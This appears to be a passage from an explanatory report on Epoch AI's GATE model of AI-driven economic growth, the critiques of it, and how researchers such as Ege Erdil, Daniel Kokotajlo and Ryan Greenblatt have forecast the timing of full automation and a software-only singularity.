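Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), published when the model was released, describes those patterns more loosely, with growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% during automation and enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The second pattern assumes that every task can eventually be automated.

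Potlogea and Ho's conclusion was milder than the simulation results. They thought it was a mistake to put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99%. They therefore rejected the confident scepticism that they considered dominant among economists.

### Why it might be too fast

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Growth that fast would have to reach people who mine ore by hand as well as office workers. GATE counts physical tasks among those that AI can do, but it doesn't require anyone to build the robots. Fradkin compared building them to replacing the world's cars with electric ones, which is still far from finished. Epoch AI had acknowledged this omission when it launched GATE and blamed it for some of the unrealistic results.

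Benzell also objected to using a single value of ρ, which implies that trimming hedges and driving buses can replace each other as well as any other two tasks can. He argued that even if most tasks are fairly easy to substitute, a few essential ones could still limit output, so he advised users to choose a more negative value. Potlogea and Ho replied in effect that they had tried this, and that growth usually still accelerated greatly even with much stricter bottlenecks.

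The example above suggests why. With ρ at −5, the strictest value Epoch recommends, unlimited AI on 30% of tasks raises output by only 5% if workers stay in their current tasks. If they can move, output rises by 32%, mostly because more people do the tasks that AI cannot. GATE's default assumption that workers move freely therefore weakens the bottleneck considerably. Retraining a miner or a driver takes time, but GATE allows only instant movement or none.

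Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, had a different concern, that a fixed ρ cannot represent how the relationship between people and AI will probably change as AI improves. An AI system that now helps an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. Golub thought such changes could alter the model's main predictions. The *GATE* paper lists this among its limitations, but Epoch has not tested how much it matters.

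The model also leaves out regulation. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* argues that regulatory, legal and social friction, which Epoch left out, is what matters most if AI does not take off. Benzell wanted a setting for how far governments speed up or slow down automation. Users can imitate some policies, for instance by capping training runs, but the model does not represent a rule that only a human may act as a judge. Epoch said it might add such rules in later versions.

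The planner also takes the place of all competition between companies. In reality, several laboratories train similar models at the same time, and Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five to allow for the duplication. That change would be less than one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the uncertainty in R.

His larger complaint was that GATE calculates how much the world invests from the preferences of one average household, although automation would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save very different amounts. A year earlier, he had advised Besiroglu to let users choose the saving rate. The saving rate matters because GATE's early growth comes from the planner's huge investment, which brings automation forward to the 2020s.

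Golub accepted the planner as a reasonable starting point, but he doubted that the world necessarily does too little AI research, since companies also ignore harms such as political instability and the loss of control over weapons. Potlogea and Ho agreed that anyone using their investment result should weigh it against such harms. Golub praised the treatment of chips and algorithms and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal.

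### Why it might be too slow

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch, thought the model made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman AI. He ran the scenario that Epoch offered as its 95th percentile and found it much less aggressive than his own median expectation. GATE caps AI capability at the ability to do every task people do. Once AI reaches that cap, the planner stops training, and Epoch AI warns that the results near and after full automation are probably poor.

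A software-only singularity, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing much more hardware, is also practically impossible in GATE. Research depends on money, so algorithms can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, which Potlogea and Ho estimate at above 1,000%. People who expect such a singularity think AI researchers could bring it about inside a few companies while the rest of the economy looked much the same, but no choice of settings in GATE reproduces that scenario.

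AI in GATE discovers only better chips and better AI. The model keeps technology in the rest of the economy constant, so AI never invents a drug or a more efficient engine. This leaves out one of the arguments in Erdil and Besiroglu's review, that a larger workforce would make more discoveries. Epoch omitted this effect partly because including it would often make growth accelerate until consumption became infinite, which would leave the model's planner with no sensible optimum.

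Other technical omissions have the opposite effect. GATE sets no limit on training data. It also leaves out the difficulty of moving data between chips, which Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph found in 2024 could severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Full automation in the example takes 10³⁴ effective FLOP. Better algorithms can supply at most a factor of 10,000, which leaves at least 10³⁰ physical FLOP, enough for that limit to apply by Erdil's own estimate.

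Potlogea and Ho took some comfort from critics attacking GATE from both sides. But the errors may not cancel, because they affect different periods. Regulation, retraining and the need to build robots matter most in the first years of automation, when they would delay the growth that GATE produces almost at once. New inventions and superhuman AI matter more later, and could make the eventual acceleration larger than in the model. The case for a large acceleration at some point is therefore much stronger than the case for any of GATE's dates.

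Benzell and Fradkin similarly did not trust the model for prediction, but thought it gave economists and AI researchers a common set of assumptions to argue about. Fradkin added that many people at Epoch did not believe in a two-year takeoff and expected something more like 30 years.

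## Why did some Epoch researchers expect automation to take decades?

Fradkin's figure of 30 years matches the view of Ege Erdil, who started GATE and probably had the longest timelines of anyone at Epoch. He had held such views well before GATE. In November 2023, Oliver Habryka asked Erdil, Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI Timelines* when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years. The longest of their three median estimates was ten times the shortest.

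| Date | Who | Event | Median or best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Kokotajlo | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 4 years |
| November 2023 | Cotra | The same | 13 years |
| November 2023 | Erdil | The same | 40 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any job that people could do remotely | About 30 years |
| March 2025 | Erdil | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years in a row | About 35 years |
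| March 2025 | Matthew Barnett | The same | 10 to 15 years |
| March 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 30% | 20 years or slightly more |
| April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 20 years |
| April 2025 | Tamay Besiroglu | The same | About 20% sooner than Erdil |
| September 2025 | Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman | AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2034 and 2035 |

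The March figures come from an episode of Epoch AI's podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Barnett, another Epoch researcher, said his own forecasts were close to the most aggressive at Epoch and that Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho held similar views. Erdil wrote a month later that "many others at Epoch" had much shorter timelines than his estimate of 20 or 30 years, which was never the institute's position.

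The forecasts in the table also cover different events. A growth forecast depends on how widely companies use AI, as well as on what AI can do. Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would push growth above 30%, which is why his date for that growth was later.

Erdil's forecast for the automation of remote work fell from 40 years to 20 in a year and a half. He explained the drop from 40 years to 30 on the podcast that Epoch AI released in March. In 2023 he had expected the leading laboratories to take ten years to reach annual revenues of $30 billion to $100 billion, but by 2025 OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion by 2029, and he found that plausible. He didn't explain the further drop to 20 years when he published that forecast in April.

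Erdil built compute-based models but expected a much longer delay than they implied. In the 2023 dialogue, he said that if he were sure of Davidson's takeoff model, he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that he would look back in 30 years and think the model had captured most of what mattered. If it turned out to be wrong in some important way, he would expect a long wait, because he saw no other clear path to such AI. His estimate of 40 years was an average over both possibilities.

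### Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue

By April 2025, Erdil had a different argument. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he chose to extrapolate Nvidia's revenue to estimate the date of full remote automation. No benchmark measures progress towards it, and he thought impressions of how clever AI has become were too vague. Nvidia sells chips to AI laboratories and large technology companies, and it publishes its results every quarter.

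Erdil first estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Labour earns about 60% of US output, and the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman had estimated that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. That makes remote work worth about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. Since the country produces about a quarter of world output, Erdil multiplied by four to get $30 trillion, then lowered the figure to $20 trillion because most other countries have fewer such jobs.

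At its average pace of growth, Nvidia's annual revenue would reach $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had risen by a fairly steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that linear pace it would take centuries. Erdil thought the truth was in between, and assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled, compared with 50% under linear growth. Internet companies had slowed down in this way. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil gave full automation of remote work within ten years a 30% chance.

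Erdil thought that any slowdown would put automation decades away, and that the exact rate of slowdown affected only the date. A quick calculation suggests that his argument needs a fairly sharp slowdown, for which it relies on the precedent of the internet. In early 2025, Nvidia's annualised revenue was about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year and growth then slows by 30% per doubling, all seven take 26 years. If growth slows by 20% per doubling, they take 15 years, and at 10% they take only ten.

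Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $463 billion annualised, up 103% from a year earlier. Over that year, annualised revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter, three times as fast as on Erdil's straight line. Doubling in a year matches his fastest curve, and if that pace continued, Nvidia's annualised revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032.

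Less than two years of data cannot rule out his middle curve, since internet revenue doubled annually for a decade before it slowed. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a rise of 12%, after 20% in the latest quarter. But if growth began to fall by 30% per doubling today, Nvidia would reach the threshold around 2041, about ten years earlier than if the decline had begun in early 2025.

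AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than Erdil had come to expect. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. Erdil had called revenue the most informative thing he had been wrong about, so by his own standard this is a reason to shorten his timelines again. Besiroglu, however, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that $100 billion of revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would.

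The larger difficulty is that revenue may be the wrong measure. Kokotajlo had argued in 2023 that much of the work of making AI useful goes into products for the general public, and that a laboratory could use the same abilities internally much sooner. That internal use would add little to revenue. The $20 trillion threshold is also based on today's wages. If AI could do a job for a tenth of the wage, remote work might be fully automated while the industry's revenue was still far below that threshold.

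### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil did not expect AI to be that cheap, at least at first. He relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals good at seeing, moving and pursuing goals, but very little time to make people good at algebra. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimated that they are only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research agent. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on the remaining tasks.

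On this view, AI will need at least as much computation to do remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. Like Cotra, Erdil estimated a brain's computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁵ for all the people in the world. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He calculated that if prices kept falling at the current rate, spending of $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ FLOP per second in 20 years, about ten times the total for human brains. He considered 20 years a good default estimate for when AI's work would become more important to the economy than people's.

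These numbers fit an earlier date just as well. Growth at a constant rate between his two figures would let AI match all human brains in about 15 years. But most people do not work remotely, and many do not work at all. Matching the brains of a billion remote workers, probably a high estimate, would take about 11 years.

The comparison also assumes that AI will use computation about as efficiently as people do. As evidence, Erdil pointed to the industry's revenue per chip. In early 2025 it was about $10,000 a year for each H100, an Nvidia chip that performs roughly as many operations per second as he estimated a brain does. That is close to world output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although the models had become far better.

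Revenue per chip has probably not risen much since then either. At $10,000 per chip, $100 billion of revenue requires the equivalent of ten million H100s. Erdil's figures imply about four million at the end of 2024, and Nvidia's sales over the past year were at least three times those of 2024, so the supply of chips may have grown as fast as the revenue. That fits his prediction but is weak evidence about productivity, because if many companies rent out similar chips and models, competition keeps the price of AI's work near the cost of running the AI, however useful the work is to the customer.

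More recent estimates of cost and capacity look less favourable to his view. In a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the best AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. Neither result settles the matter, because Emberson and Roodman measured mathematics, science and games of skill, where Moravec's paradox would suggest rapid gains, and having enough chips to run 100 million agents does not mean that those agents can do 100 million jobs.

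### Ordinary work or automated research

The shortest timelines usually assume that AI will learn to do AI research long before it can do most other jobs, and that a software-only singularity will follow. Erdil put the chance of such a singularity in the next decade at only about 10%, counting it as one if algorithms improved ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing hardware no more than doubled.

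Erdil and Barnett had set out the economic case in March 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They estimated that spending on research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988, while investment in machines and buildings accounted for about half. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argued that a company that wants to make money from AI should therefore automate ordinary work first. Besiroglu told Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion", because changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well.

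This argument is good on where most of the value lies but weaker on what will happen first. Research done by a limited number of people may have added little to growth, but a laboratory could gain a great deal by automating its own research. Erdil and Barnett accepted that fully automated research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They had two separate reasons to doubt that it would come early or lead to runaway progress.

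The first reason is that research involves more than abstract thinking. Of 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists, Erdil and Barnett thought only six needed abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important tasks. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. They argued that by the time AI could do all of this, it could also do most other jobs. The example is not very close to the case in dispute, because AI researchers work mostly at computers.

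Their second reason applies directly to AI research. New algorithms come from experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI supplied unlimited research effort but the number of chips stayed the same, chips would soon limit progress. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, which Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated at 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If effort and chips were equally important in AI research and had the same elasticity, unlimited effort would make progress at most about five times faster, short of Erdil's tenfold acceleration. (This calculation is not Epoch's.) With an elasticity of one or above, there would be no limit. Erdil and Barnett said they knew of no good estimate for AI research, and Erdil called his arguments on the whole question "not very strong".

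Patel put the opposing case to Erdil and Besiroglu shortly after he interviewed Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*. Better software lets a laboratory run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, and those copies then find further improvements. Much of their work would consist of small optimisations that many copies can search for in parallel. Laboratories are also buying more chips every year, so research could accelerate without relying on a fixed supply of chips for experiments. In 2023, Cotra had agreed with Erdil that AI was poor at transferring what it had learned from one field to another, but she thought laboratories could still speed up research by training it directly on AI research.

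Greenblatt objected that Erdil's case, like GATE, left out superhuman AI. He asked readers to imagine a world in which the cleverest person was only as clever as today's average and everybody thought 50 times more slowly. He argued that technology would surely advance far more slowly in that world, so adding millions of workers who are much faster and cleverer than people should speed it up in ours. Erdil did not expect AIs to be much faster than people when they first automated remote work. But developers can already pay extra to run a model faster, and Greenblatt thought they would do so wherever speed was most valuable, long before AI had automated everything else.

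Forecasters have since come to expect automated research sooner. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the result of a small model whose inputs are described there as "basically educated guesses".

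All of these are forecasts. Direct measurement of how much research AI can do is still at an early stage. In June 2026, Epoch AI published what it called a first attempt at a full list, which had more than sixty tasks. Staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, but a single set of ratings is not enough to measure how fast the scores are rising.

AI has advanced much further in mathematics than Erdil and Besiroglu's comments in 2025 suggested. They told Patel that no reasoning model had come up with a mathematical concept of even slight interest. That September, a speaker on an Epoch AI podcast said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A proof found with AI followed 14 months later. But Erdil had also said that automating mathematics would do little for the economy, because mathematicians are a tiny part of it and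 progress elsewhere depends on many other things.

He and Besiroglu cared more about whether AI can cope with unfamiliar situations over long periods. Besiroglu said he would change his view substantially if AI could finish a newly released video game that it had never seen. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on a similar test, in which Benjamin Ou and Greg Burnham had leading models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times. The models did not improve with practice and scored far below expert players. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says the difference between tidy tasks and messy real work is still one of the four biggest unresolved questions in the field.

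It is too early to say who is right about a software-only singularity. Progress in coding and mathematics supports the view that AI research will be automated early. But it does not show how much a shortage of chips would slow the research afterwards, and the speed of the acceleration depends on that.

### Mechanize and later forecasts

Erdil published his case for long timelines nine days after announcing that he was starting a company to automate work. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on 17 April, described a business that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI agents. The agents would learn to use computers, coordinate with others and finish long tasks that have no clear measure of success. The founders said their goal was to fully automate the economy, and they estimated the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year.

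The business rests on the same two claims as the March essay, that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work and that AI cannot yet do that work reliably. The founders therefore had a financial interest in those claims. That interest explains their long timelines less easily, since investors would presumably have preferred a shorter wait.

Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch by then, and that Erdil and Besiroglu planned to stay for about another month. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics feared that Epoch's research had been helping to develop more powerful AI.

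In May 2025, the three founders restated their view in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) that AI already beat most software engineers on narrow coding tasks but that engineers still had to supervise it closely. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks published forecasts by Erdil, Besiroglu and 13 others. Besiroglu was one of the few who moved their date later between 2023 and 2025. Every forecaster on the list who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

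Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Edelman, its head of data, stayed at Epoch and expected automation sooner than Erdil did, though with little confidence. Both said they had put little effort into their numbers. In the table, 2034 is a most likely year, while 2035 came with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The 2034 estimate was based on training runs becoming about a thousand times larger by 2030, a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and on the hardest cognitive tasks taking a few years more. The two thought this could raise economic growth to perhaps 10% a year, but that much faster growth might require robots.

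In February 2026 an Epoch AI researcher made much more specific predictions about AI doing parts of the researcher's own job. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. An AI agent had done some of it but had trouble with the footnotes. The researcher gave a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028.
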